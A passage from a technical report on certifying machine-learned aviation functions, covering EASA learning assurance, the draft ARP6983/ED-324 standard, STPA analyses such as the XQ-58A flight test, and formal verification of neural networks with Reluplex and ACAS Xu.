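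Developers also create new requirements as they work, and EASA expects them to report these to the safety assessment team. Suppose the data team shrinks the camera images to speed up training, which reduces the distance at which the network can recognise a sign from 85 metres to 70. At full taxi speed, the aircraft needs 66 metres for the pilot to react and the brakes to stop it. That leaves 4 metres for detection, enough for only two or three images. The system needs six detections, so the alert would always come too late.

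In the data management step, developers collect, label and clean the images and divide them into training, validation and test sets. Checks should catch wrong labels, conditions the images don't cover, and distortions caused by a particular camera or careless cleaning. Traceability here applies to data instead of code, so developers must be able to trace every image to its source and repeat every change they made to it.

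Labels need to be more accurate than the test that relies on them. If 2% of the images labelled as showing a sign do not contain one, a perfect detector will appear to miss 2% of signs, which is more than the sign detector test's tolerance of 1.2 percentage points. Failing to label real signs is more dangerous. If labellers overlook signs washed out by low sun, they will mark those images as empty, and the images will not count towards the miss rate. The network could then miss every one of these signs and still get a good score.

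EASA wants the test set to have no data point in common with the other two sets. Read literally, this rule would let a developer train on one image of a sign and test on the next image, which looks almost the same. Developers need to keep all the images of an encounter in the same set, as Dario and colleagues did with the images of each runway.

### Training and verification

Before training, developers record the type of model, how they will choose its starting weights, and the loss function, which is the formula that training is meant to minimise. They must also describe how the loss relates to the performance they want. This should expose mismatches, such as a loss that treats missing one sign 12 times the same as missing 12 signs once each.

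EASA also asks developers to analyse whether training is stable. They can retrain the network from different random weights, or with a few training images replaced, and see whether the resulting networks perform about equally well. A large difference suggests that a good result was partly luck. This check is more useful for the next version, which the same process has to produce. It reveals little about the network that will fly, since its weights are fixed and developers can measure its errors directly.

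Another objective is to put a mathematical limit on how much worse the network may perform on new data than on its training data, to guard against a network that has merely memorised its examples. One well-known limit depends on the number of training examples, *n*, and the VC dimension, *d*, which measures how complicated a pattern a type of model can fit. With a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, the gap is less than

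√[(*d* ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *n*]

For a VC dimension of 10,000, which is modest for a neural network, a million training images give a limit of 23 percentage points. Reducing this to the sign detector's 1.2 points would take more than 800 million training images, whereas Hoeffding's inequality requires only 26,393 independent test images. Until tighter limits are available, EASA suggests relying on a large test set.

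To verify the trained network, developers first measure its performance on the test set, which should reveal any failure to generalise. They then look for brittleness by adding sensor noise, testing the extremes of the ODD and trying conditions such as snow and fog. They also test it on images from outside the ODD and search for inputs that make it fail.

EASA's closest substitute for structural coverage is to evaluate the network's performance across all pairs of ODD parameters. A dataset the size of the usable LARD runway data could easily cover every pair and still miss most combinations of five parameters.

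A more basic difference from code coverage is that ODD coverage cannot reveal a condition the developers did not think of, because it compares the tests with a list they wrote. A code coverage tool compares the tests with the program itself, so it can find a line everybody had forgotten.

### Checking that the same network flies

Developers train networks on powerful computers, but the aircraft may have only a small approved processor. They therefore remove the parts needed only for training, convert the model to another format and sometimes store its numbers less precisely. Any of these changes could alter the network's outputs, so test results from the original network might not apply to the one on the aircraft.

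Even the order of additions can matter. Suppose a processor keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, the result rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total rounds to 1.01. Real processors keep more digits, but a network may perform millions of additions for each image.

Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, propose a way to control these differences. Let *f* be the right answer for an image, *f*₁ the trained model's answer and *f*₂ the answer of the version on the aircraft. Then

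|*f*₂ − *f*| ≤ |*f*₁ − *f*| + |*f*₂ − *f*₁|

If the runway network's estimates are allowed to be wrong by at most 3 metres, and the trained model's largest error on the test images is 2.6 metres, the version on the aircraft may differ from the trained model by up to 0.4 metres on those images. If the largest error were 3 metres, the version on the aircraft would have to match the trained model exactly.

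A classifier can be checked by counting the answers that a small change in its scores could flip. Suppose the trained detector finds the sign in 9,150 of 10,000 images, and the implementation could change the scores enough to lose 120 of those detections. The implemented detector would still find the sign in at least 9,030 of the images, or 90.3%, which meets the 90% requirement.

How large the differences may become depends on how much of the calculation the developers specify. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels, each including those above it in the table.

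| Level | What the description of the model specifies |
|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical formulas |
| SL1 | The number format, such as 8-bit integers, and what happens if a result is too large for it |
| SL2 | The order of every addition and multiplication, and the approximations used for functions such as the exponential |
| SL3 | How the processor carries out and rounds each operation, so that the outputs match exactly |

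Their formula for the mean squared error underestimates how much the error can increase. If the implementation's estimates differ from the trained model's by up to *ε*, the formula allows for an increase of *ε*² + 2*ε*|*b*|, where *b* is the trained model's average error, counting errors to the left as negative and errors to the right as positive. Suppose the runway network is 1 metre too far left on half the images and 1 metre too far right on the others. Then *b* is zero and the mean squared error is 1. If the implementation moves every estimate another 0.1 metres away from the true position, the mean squared error rises by 0.21 to 1.21, but the formula allows for an increase of only 0.01. Replacing |*b*| with the average size of the errors would correct the formula.

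In several industrial cases, Valot and colleagues found that the implemented models could keep the required properties even with less precise numbers or on an embedded processor. Checking this is the part of learning assurance closest to conventional verification, because the developers have both versions of the network and can compare their outputs on any image. They need labelled images only to check whether either version gives the right answer. The choice of processor can still cause problems, and EASA considers that graphics processors need their own guidance because existing guidance does not cover their complex internal interference.

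### A draft standard that stops at level C

The joint committee is drafting a standard for this work, which SAE will publish as ARP6983 and EUROCAE as ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA that August, describes the seventh draft. The standard treats the learned models and the processing of their data as a single unit. Existing standards still apply to the aircraft and system around this unit, and to the software and hardware that implement it.

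The draft covers only supervised models trained offline, and it excludes security and human factors. Developers must first carry out a functional hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if the result is a development assurance level (DAL) above C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

Publication of ED-324 has been delayed. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. As of early December 2026, the EUROCAE working group's web page, *Artificial Intelligence*, still lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December. The group is also preparing use cases and an analysis of what the standard would need for reinforcement learning, both targeted for June 2027.

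On large aeroplanes, the ceiling excludes functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. The sign detector is allowed if it only supports the pilots, because it is then level D, but on an uncrewed aircraft it might need level B, which would exclude it. The runway alignment system is level A, so it is excluded even with pilots on board. The ceiling therefore restricts uncrewed aircraft the most.

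The ceiling is less strict for the smallest class of aeroplane, where the FAA assigns level C even to catastrophic failure conditions. The draft could in principle apply to functions on these aeroplanes that it excludes on an airliner, although a regulator could still refuse them. Conventional practice can also allow a part a lower level than the function it serves if an independent part would compensate for its failure. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not lower the level of a learned component merely because it belongs to a larger system.

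### General rules in Europe, individual approvals in the United States

EASA started with general guidance, while the FAA started with individual applications. EASA's Concept Paper is not binding, but the agency can apply it to a project through special conditions. EASA initially excludes learned components at levels A and B. The 2024 issue also limits unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, to level D.

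In November 2025 EASA proposed its first rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposed rules cover Levels 1 and 2, in which AI assists people or works with them. The comment period closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not yet responded to the comments, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

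EASA's proposed third issue of the Concept Paper, released in June 2026, goes further than the earlier proposed rules. It adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. An aircraft that lands without supervision is at Level 3, so the proposed rules would not cover it even if all its learned functions were at level C or below.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the new issue, describes a further proposal that would allow a reduction of one assurance level for a system that makes operations safer overall, but never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. Developers would then do less checking because of an expected benefit, so they would need good evidence of that benefit before the system entered service.

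The FAA has taken a more gradual approach. Its 2024 roadmap keeps existing methods unless they are clearly inadequate and begins with low-criticality functions. It limits initial approvals to *learned* systems, which no longer change, and excludes *learning* systems, which continue to change in service. Applicants and the FAA agree on the necessary evidence case by case, in documents called issue papers.

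Collins Aerospace used this process for a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, a level D function. The company described the network's ODD, training data and training process, and submitted test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper setting out how such evidence could meet its regulations. The network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing power. This was an easy case because Collins could use that algorithm to calculate the right answer for any input, whereas developers have no such algorithm for photographs of a runway.

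### Does a better process make a better network?

The draft standard's supporters argue that a disciplined process is adequate at lower levels if the network also meets specified performance thresholds. SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Engineers would set these thresholds at the system level, and the process would limit development errors. The ceiling at level C would limit the harm if both the thresholds and the process proved inadequate. Regulators' acceptance of DO-178C is a precedent for relying on process, since its levels do not correspond to measured failure rates.

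Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that the draft concentrates on how developers work rather than on the network they produce. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for the deployed system and provide evidence that it meets them. These requirements cover the system's precision, its expected error on new inputs, the statistical confidence in its outputs, its sensitivity to small changes, and its behaviour inside and outside the ODD. They also address whether the data cover all valid inputs.

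This concern stems from a lack of evidence that a more rigorous process leads to fewer errors in a learned model. Learning assurance has hardly any service experience, whereas conventional software has decades of it. Evidence about individual steps is also thin. For example, the MLEAP project's attempts to correct unbalanced data were inconclusive. Werner and colleagues add that, for many of EASA's objectives, regulators give no guidance on which tools and methods to use, so two companies could claim to meet the same objective after doing very different amounts of work.

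The effect of a development step on errors would be easier to study in networks than in hand-written programs. Researchers could train 50 networks with the step and 50 without it, then compare their errors on new data. Doing the same with 100 teams of programmers would be too expensive.

For level D functions on large aeroplanes, the disagreement makes little practical difference. Confirming a failure rate below 10⁻³ per hour with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 hours without a failure, so developers can test whether their process worked. At level C the limit is 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the same test takes about 300,000 hours. Developers who cannot run it would have to rely on the process for the rest of their confidence, which makes the FAA's objection much more serious at level C.

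Measurement cannot entirely replace the development process, because the measurements depend on it. Wrong labels can make a bad network look good, and so can test images nearly identical to the training images. Developers can find these problems only by checking how they handled the data. The case for strict data management is therefore stronger than the case for stable training, which does not change the errors of the network that flies.

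## Unsafe control actions: analysing control instead of component failure

An aircraft can crash even if every component meets its requirements. In 2012 a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow so softly, and in enough crosswind, that the switches in its landing gear did not register weight on the wheels. Without that signal, the thrust reversers, which direct the engines' thrust forwards to slow the aircraft, would not deploy. The pilots assumed the reversers had deployed and increased engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft sped up instead and hit a highway embankment.

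Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe this accident in their handbook on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Leveson developed at MIT. A fault tree built from component failures could easily omit such an accident. STPA analysts instead start by asking which commands would be dangerous, in what circumstances, and why a person or a computer might give them anyway. A learned function can give a dangerous command while working as built, so it is an obvious candidate for STPA.

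### The four steps

The first step is to list the *losses*, the outcomes that the people responsible want to prevent. McCafferty and Bumgardner, in *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator Test*, list four for a remotely piloted model of an Airbus A320 with six electric propellers: harm to people, damage to the aircraft, damage to infrastructure, and loss of the mission or its data. A *hazard* is a state of the system that would lead to a loss, such as loss of controlled flight. Analysts turn each hazard into a constraint, here that the aircraft must remain in controlled flight.

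Unlike a failure condition, a hazard in this sense does not have to result from a failure or an error. The analysis therefore covers a network's wrong answer if it can lead the aircraft off the runway, and engineers need not decide whether that answer counts as a failure.

The second step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram in which commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. Each controller, whether a person or a machine, has a *process model*, which represents whatever it controls, and a *control algorithm*, which uses that model to choose commands. Drawing the diagram can itself teach analysts about the system. McCafferty and Bumgardner's team had thought one unit was a controller until the designers explained that it was only a network switch.

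In the third step, analysts look for *unsafe control actions*, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. There are four types:

- The controller does not give a command that is needed.
- It gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances.
- It gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops the command too soon or applies it for too long.

The team found 73 unsafe control actions among the model aircraft's 33 commands. One was raising the flaps at low speed, which could make the aircraft stall.

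The fourth step is to write *loss scenarios*, which explain why a controller might take an unsafe control action. The operator might raise the flaps because they think the aircraft is flying faster than it is. The display may show the wrong airspeed or not mark the stall speed. The team responded with procedures, such as checking the airspeed on a second display and saying each command aloud before giving it.

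### Aborting a landing with too little fuel

In *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, Bowers and Thomas analyse an uncrewed aircraft that lands by itself and can abort the landing if conditions look unsafe. A remote operator can force it to land. The unsafe control action is aborting the landing when the aircraft has too little fuel for another approach.

The chain of events starts when the software overestimates the crosswind on the ground. It estimates this crosswind from the aircraft's sideslip (the angle between its nose and the oncoming air) at a certain height, instead of measuring it at the landing site. On this occasion the crosswind on the ground is acceptable, but the sideslip is high, so the software classifies the crosswind as too strong. Its rule for that case is to abort immediately, without waiting for a measurement lower down, and the rule ranks crosswind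 above low fuel.

The operator also wrongly believes that the aircraft will land. The operator knows that fuel is low, has a report that the crosswind on the ground is fine, and has received a confirmation of the landing that took no account of crosswind. The designers considered a separate crosswind reading redundant, so the operator cannot see the crosswind value the aircraft is using and has no reason to intervene. When the aircraft aborts without warning, the operator's natural response is to request another landing, which the aircraft will abort for the same reason.

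Suppose, for illustration, that the aircraft has 10 minutes of fuel when it first aborts a landing, and a new approach takes 6 minutes. If it aborts the second approach a minute before touchdown, it has 5 minutes of fuel left, which is too little for a third. The operator therefore has to force the landing during the second approach, before finding out that the aircraft is going to abort it.

No component fails in this chain. The analysis also identifies what to change: the aircraft could warn the operator before aborting, show its estimate of the crosswind, measure it again at a lower altitude, or give priority to low fuel. A conventional hazard assessment could list the unwanted abort too, but engineers might then count the operator's intervention as a safeguard. In STPA the operator is another controller whose beliefs may be wrong, so analysts have to ask what the operator would know at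 that moment.

### The XQ-58A flight of July 2023

Besides the illustrative aborted landing, Bowers and Thomas report an analysis of a real aircraft with a learned controller. In July 2023 the US Air Force tested neural networks as the controllers of an XQ-58A, an uncrewed jet. It was the first flight test in which learned agents flew an aircraft from the largest US military class of drones. Developers had trained the agents in simulation with reinforcement learning. The agents received data on the aircraft's state, its safety limits and nearby objects, and commanded its roll rate, throttle and vertical acceleration. The aircraft and the agents came from separate programmes.

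The test team relied on three layers of protection. The aircraft's flight computer restricted each command to a permitted range and disabled the agent if the aircraft exceeded its speed or altitude limits. The agent had also learned to stay within the limits and would switch itself off if it broke them. A remote pilot could disable the agent at any time, and had to do so if it exceeded any of a list of limits.

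Before the flight, the team held three STPA sessions, which took eleven days including training. They treated the agent as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the protections could handle every situation that resulted. The table shows a simplified version of their control structure.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Test conductor | Start or abort a test, keep clear of weather and other aircraft | Voice reports, including from the pilot of a chase aircraft |
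| Remote pilot | Switch autonomy mode on or off, fly the aircraft, start a recovery | State of the aircraft, whether autonomy mode is on, reason for any automatic disable |
| Autonomy operator | Load the agent's task, disable the agent | The agent's status and commands |
| Agent | Roll rate, vertical acceleration, throttle, request or give up control | State of the aircraft, its limits, consent to take control |
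| Flight computer | Limit the agent's commands, disable it, level the aircraft and return it to the remote pilot | Airspeed, altitude, acceleration, attitude |

The team first found that the command limiters were too simple. They checked each command separately, so they could not block an unsafe combination. For example, a hard pull-up and a closed throttle may each be permitted, but together they can slow the aircraft until it stalls. The limiters also did not take earlier commands into account. With a roll-rate limit of 30 degrees per second, an agent could command 10 to the left, then 15 to the right, then 20 to the left, and every command would pass while the aircraft rocked more and more violently. The team recommended a mechanism that prevents unsafe manoeuvres.

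The second finding was that the team could not easily change the speeds and altitudes that triggered the automatic disable, so they could test it only by flying the aircraft to its real limits. With an adjustable altitude floor, they could have raised it temporarily and tested the mechanism with plenty of height to spare. They recommended flexible limits and asked for test crews to have a say earlier in the design.

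The third was that the remote pilot could not directly see what the agent was doing. The display showed whether autonomy mode was on, but the agent was not always in control when it was. A pilot who misread the display might wait for the agent to correct a dive when nobody was flying the aircraft. The team recommended an unambiguous indication of the agent's status.

By then the design was fixed, and some problems got what Bowers and Thomas call "band-aids". Extra test procedures could reduce the remaining risks but tended to be heavy-handed. Bowers and Thomas conclude that the three layers were effective but imperfect, and recommend applying STPA during design.

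### What the black-box assumption gains and costs

The team assumed that the agent could do anything, so the analysis did not depend on the agent's weights. They did not need to know how often the agent made mistakes or whether its simulator was realistic. The findings about the limiters and the pilot's display would still hold if the developers retrained the agent.

The assumption works only if the rest of the system has time to respond. The XQ-58A had no one on board, and at altitude there was usually room to level the aircraft and hand it back to the remote pilot. The runway alignment system has much less room. An aircraft moving at 60 metres per second and pointing 5 degrees away from the centre line drifts sideways at about 5 metres per second, and would cross the edge of a 45-metre-wide runway in just over 4 seconds. If we assumed that this system's networks could output anything at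 any time, the analysis would show only that the design needs some other protection, such as a trusted monitor with a backup.

The assumption also does not help developers improve the network. It treats all possible outputs equally, including many the agent would never produce, so the analysis cannot show which weaknesses need more training.

### The wheel brake comparison

Showing that STPA finds more than the conventional process is harder than its supporters suggest. The best-known comparison uses a wheel brake system from a worked example in the 1996 edition of ARP4761, the guideline on safety assessment. In a 2014 report, *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to the same system and found hazards that the original analysis had omitted, especially ones involving software, human factors and operations. In a 2015 conference paper on the work, *A Comparison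 of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*, Fleming, Thomas and Leveson argue that the conventional process has limited effectiveness for modern complex systems.

STPA's creator and close collaborators ran the comparison, and they could read the conventional analysis before they started. That analysis is a worked example meant to teach a method, so it is probably less thorough than the analysis of a real aircraft. In a mailing-list discussion of the report, Ladkin (2014) accepts that redoing a worked example is a standard way to compare methods, but warns against overgeneralising from it. Ladkin notes that a common response to such papers is that any PhD student can improve a technique until it does better on one particular example.

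Ladkin nonetheless agrees that the usual aerospace methods miss important hazards. They did not find the software error behind the sudden pitching of a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 near Perth in 2005. But STPA also misses problems. In 2010 Daniel Jackson found some by applying Alloy, a formal modelling tool, to an STPA example from a book by Leveson. One of Ladkin's colleagues then found more with a third method. These results suggest that a second analysis of the same system will often find something new, whichever method comes second. Ladkin would start by adding completeness checks to the existing methods.

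### The stall-warning study

Nanda, Jahagirdar and Erabhovi (2026), in *An Integrated Model-Based Safety Analysis of Stall Warning and Protection Systems*, compared the methods on a system that their Indian laboratory, CSIR-NAL, is developing. The system, which has no learned components, measures the angle of attack, shakes the control column to warn of a stall, and pushes the column forward if the pilot does not respond.

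The functional hazard assessment identified eight failure conditions, and the fault trees gave 12 minimal combinations of faults. STPA gave 31 unsafe control actions, including nine described as critical hazards that the other two methods had missed. These totals count different things, so the larger number does not show that STPA is more thorough. A single failure condition, such as an unannounced loss of the whole system, may cover a dozen unsafe control actions.

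The count of nine is also hard to check, because the paper doesn't list all nine. It describes only the stick pusher activating late when sensor data drops out intermittently, and an unannounced error in the angle of attack during extreme manoeuvres. But the paper's summary of the hazard assessment already includes an unannounced angle-of-attack error, which it rates as catastrophic, so only the extreme manoeuvres are new. The late activation may be a real addition; none of the 31 entries mentions the stick pusher by name.

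The list of 31 has other weaknesses. Three entries about adjusting the control surfaces repeat the three before them, and six entries for the co-pilot mirror six for the pilot, which leaves 22 if repeats count once. Several entries are not commands. For example, an "error in pitch angle output" is a malfunction that belongs in a conventional assessment.

The conventional side of the comparison also looks weak. The only fault combination the paper shows for a failure of stall protection requires both the angle-of-attack sensor and the stick pusher's actuator to fail. Unless there is a second pusher, losing the actuator alone should be enough. The paper gives failure rates of 10⁻⁴ for the sensor and about 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the motor that drives the shaker and pusher. Multiplying them gives about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹, so the motor is 10,000 times more likely to fail than the motor and sensor are to fail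 together.

The same team carried out all three analyses, so what they learned from one could influence the others, and nobody independent checked the results. The study shows that engineers can fit STPA into a conventional workflow and trace its results to requirements, but it is weak evidence that STPA finds hazards a good conventional analysis would miss.

### Evidence from regulators and other comparisons

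*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports a better-designed, FAA-sponsored comparison. About 20 FAA specialists, along with experts from EASA, NASA, the Brazilian regulator ANAC and the International Civil Aviation Organization, learned STPA and applied it to real systems that other teams had already assessed in the usual way. The organisers then revealed flaws that had been discovered in service. The participants had found real flaws that the earlier teams had missed. Most also believed that STPA would have caught the problems of the 737 MAX more reliably than current practice.

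Here the conventional analyses were professional work, and the participants did not know the answers in advance. But the systems were already known to have flaws that conventional analysis had missed, so testing on them can reveal STPA's advantages but is unlikely to reveal hazards that only the conventional process finds. The findings come from surveys of the participants. Thomas is also a co-author of the STPA handbook, and the judgement about the 737 MAX was made in hindsight.

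*Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of a collision-avoidance system in which STPA found more software errors, but FMEA, the part-by-part analysis, found more component failures. This contradicts Leveson and Thomas's statement that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods had found, and more. The results suggest combining methods, as Nanda and colleagues recommend.

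Claims about the resources STPA requires also conflict. *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2024) describes the approach as orders of magnitude less expensive. McCafferty and Bumgardner found that STPA took significantly more time than their usual hazard analysis for flight tests. Different baselines may explain part of the difference, because a full certification assessment takes far more work than the usual analysis for a test flight.

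### How large an analysis becomes

Elizebeth and colleagues used STPA to study a proposed air-taxi service between London Heliport and Silverstone Aerodrome. They assumed electric aircraft that would take off vertically, with a pilot on board and no autonomy. Their analysis included the regulator, air traffic control, the operator and the landing sites, but not the inside of the aircraft. They divided the service into five phases, each with its own control structure.

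| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 317 |
| Those with high priority, which the team analysed for causes | 110 |
| Causes found | 377 |
| Requirements proposed to address them | 432 |
| Distinct high-priority requirements | 124 |
| Of these, not covered by existing regulations, policies or procedures | 56 |

Some useful findings would be hard to reach from a list of parts. For example, a radar controller might clear the air taxi to a height where it conflicts with another aircraft that has left its planned route without anyone noticing. The analysts proposed an automatic alert for such deviations. Of the 56 gaps, 27 also affect existing helicopter flights.

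But the team never looked for the causes of the other 207 unsafe control actions. At the same rate, a full analysis would have identified nearly 1,100 causes and produced over 1,200 requirements. The analysis covered only one route, at the coarsest level of detail, with no autonomous functions. A learned controller would add commands and feedback to every phase of flight.

The team chose the 110 with a scoring system that combined the severity of the loss, the controller's position in the hierarchy and expert judgement. The experts' judgement included how likely each action was. STPA leaves out probabilities, but the team needed estimates of likelihood to decide what to analyse first. The experts often gave very different scores to the same action, so the team used random simulation to account for the disagreement. The simulation shows how much the ranking depends on the scores, but it cannot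 establish whose scores were right.

### Working without probabilities

The analysis deliberately leaves out probabilities. McCafferty and Bumgardner explain that numbers can give a false sense of accuracy, and that doing without them made the team take every unsafe action seriously. The team had to think of circumstances in which the operator might make a mistake, instead of dismissing it by assuming the operator never would.

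Analysing control actions is a sensible way to find hazards, but it cannot show that a design meets a limit of 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁹ per hour, so engineers still need fault trees for the hardware. Leveson and Thomas reply that software and people do not fail at random, so giving them a failure probability would be meaningless. This is less convincing for a frozen network, whose failure probability developers can sometimes measure. The system around a sign detector needs a different design if the detector misses one sign in ten than if it misses one in 20,000, but the unsafe control action is the same in both cases: the system does not alert the crew when a "No Entry" sign is ahead.

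There is no settled way to combine the two kinds of result in an application for approval. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, the FAA has no guidance for applicants who want to submit an STPA, and its staff lack the experience to review one. They also report that companies have little reason to tell the regulator about a new problem found with a new method, because doing so could delay approval. Participants recommended trying STPA in pilot programmes and writing guidance for it.

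### Dependence on the analysts

The four types of unsafe control action cover the ways a command can go wrong, but nothing guarantees that an analyst will list every context. An analyst of the runway camera could write that the system must not guide the aircraft towards anything other than a runway, but would still have to think of the highway beside the airport to derive a useful test from this.

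Elizebeth and colleagues call this reliance on the analyst a significant limitation. In their study, one person sometimes reviewed the results for a whole organisation. They used a standard list of possible causes to reduce differences between analysts. Thomas and Van Houdt stress the need for an experienced facilitator, typically someone with years of practice on large projects. Such people are scarce, and until there are more, a method that depends on them will give uneven results.

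Another possible remedy is to make the method more formal. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, observed that analysts had been applying STPA ad hoc and proposed a formal structure that lets a computer generate the combinations to review. For the aborted landing, suppose the analysts list fuel as enough or too low, crosswind as acceptable or too strong, and the runway as clear or blocked. Checking each of the eight resulting contexts against the four types of unsafe control action gives 32 cases. An analyst is then unlikely to overlook low fuel with an acceptable crosswind. The computer cannot add a variable that nobody listed, and an operational design domain has the same weakness.

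### When the scenario ends at the network

The fourth step raises a separate problem for a learned controller. In the aborted landing, the analysts could trace the wrong belief to the software, where someone had written in the assumption that sideslip at altitude matches the crosswind on the ground. A reviewer can find, question and correct that assumption.

Suppose instead that a network had learned when to abort in a simulator where the wind was the same at every height. It could have learned the same false rule, because the rule always worked in that simulator. STPA would still identify the unsafe abort, but the analysts could not explain why the aircraft had treated the crosswind as too strong, beyond saying that the network had produced that output. They might suspect the rule and test for it, but they could not find it by reading the network's weights.

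The runway alignment system has the same problem. In one unsafe control action, the flight management system steers left when the aircraft is already left of the centre line. It does so because the networks' estimates are off by 4 metres at night and put the aircraft to the right of the line. The control structure does not show why the networks are less accurate at night.

An analysis can guard against an unsafe output without explaining it. The XQ-58A team never asked why the agent might command a growing oscillation, but still found that the limiters would let it through. This kind of analysis is useful where something else can catch the error in time, but less useful to developers who need to make the network itself more accurate.

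Analysts could extend the scenario by adding the developers to the control structure. STPA allows this, since Elizebeth and colleagues treated the regulator and other organisations as controllers. The unsafe control action might then be releasing a network whose errors at night exceed the tolerance, perhaps because the developers' test report averaged over all lighting conditions. The remedy is to require separate results for each lighting condition, which analysts can work out without interpreting the network's weights. The loss scenario then becomes a requirement on data or testing, which connects STPA to learning assurance.

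Published extensions for learned controllers are still at an early stage. Nanda and colleagues name AI-driven control as future work. MIT's list of STPA research includes a 2025 paper by Banik, Kim, Leveson, Thomas and others on drones that use cameras to take off and land vertically. They place printed markers at the landing site, include the vision system in the control structure and derive unsafe control actions from it. The markers give the camera a known pattern to find, which is far easier to specify than the appearance of every possible landing site. This avoids much of the difficulty of learned perception, but only at sites with markers.

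STPA can also supply precise statements for developers to check. For the runway system, one constraint might be that the networks must never output a position right of the centre line when the aircraft is more than 5 metres to the left of it. Developers can test this on labelled images, or try to prove it for a whole range of inputs.

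## Proved properties of neural networks: what formal verification covers

Even if the runway system's networks give acceptable positions for every image tested, they may give a wrong position for a slightly different image. Developers use formal verification to prove mathematically that a network's output stays acceptable for every input in a region, or to find an input for which it does not.

A formal property consists of a set of inputs *X* and a set of acceptable outputs *Y*. A network *f* satisfies the property if *f*(*x*) is in *Y* for every *x* in *X*. A program called a solver looks for a counterexample, an input in *X* whose output is outside *Y*. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. If the solver shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property.

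A classifier is *locally robust* at an input *x* if it gives the same answer for every input whose components all differ from those of *x* by at most *δ*. For the sign detector, this could mean that it still finds the sign as long as no pixel's brightness changes by more than 2%. The original answer doesn't have to be right, so a network that is 4 metres out at night can be locally robust and make the same error on all nearby inputs.

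*Input-output properties* describe a region of inputs by what those inputs mean. For example, a collision-avoidance network must never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and directly ahead.

### Splitting cases in a network with two units

Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, *z*). A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Once a solver has determined which of these two cases applies to each unit, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to analyse.

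Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, illustrate their solver on a network with one input and two ReLUs:

*y* = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*)

(They describe the output as always equal to the input, but that is true only when *x* is not negative. For *x* = −1 the output is 1.)

Suppose a developer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1 when *x* is between −1 and 1. Each unit's output is between 0 and 1, so adding the two limits shows only that *y* is at most 2. That limit is too loose because the two units can never both output 1. The solver therefore splits the problem:

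- If *x* ≥ 0, the first unit outputs *x* and the second outputs 0, so *y* = *x*, which is at most 1.
- If *x* ≤ 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs −*x*, so *y* = −*x*, which is also at most 1.

Neither case contains a counterexample, so two short calculations prove the property for infinitely many inputs. If the limit were 0.8, the first case would contain a counterexample, such as *x* = 0.9.

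A network with *n* ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. In practice, solvers can skip most of the cases. In the example, deciding that *x* ≥ 0 settled both units. Reluplex starts from trial values that may break the ReLU rule at some units, repairs those units one at a time, and splits on a unit only after five repairs. On networks with 300 ReLUs, splitting on about 10% of them often settled all the others.

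### ACAS Xu: from a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for a large grid of situations and stored the results in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Because certified aircraft computers might not have enough memory for the table, researchers built a prototype that replaced it with neural networks of less than 3 megabytes.

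The developers first tried a single network, then switched to 45 smaller ones to get answers faster, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and both aircraft's speeds. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", and a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or strong turn (3 degrees per second) in each direction. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

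Developers can compare such a network with the table at every entry, but the network must also produce outputs for situations between the entries. Earlier researchers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient because it also left some situations untested, and they used Reluplex to check ten properties.

| Property | Networks | Result |
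|---|---|---|
| For a distant, much slower aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no verdict for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| For a close aircraft directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 | Both proved for all 42 |
| The advice is consistent within a particular region (four properties) | 1 each | All proved |
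| With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No verdict |
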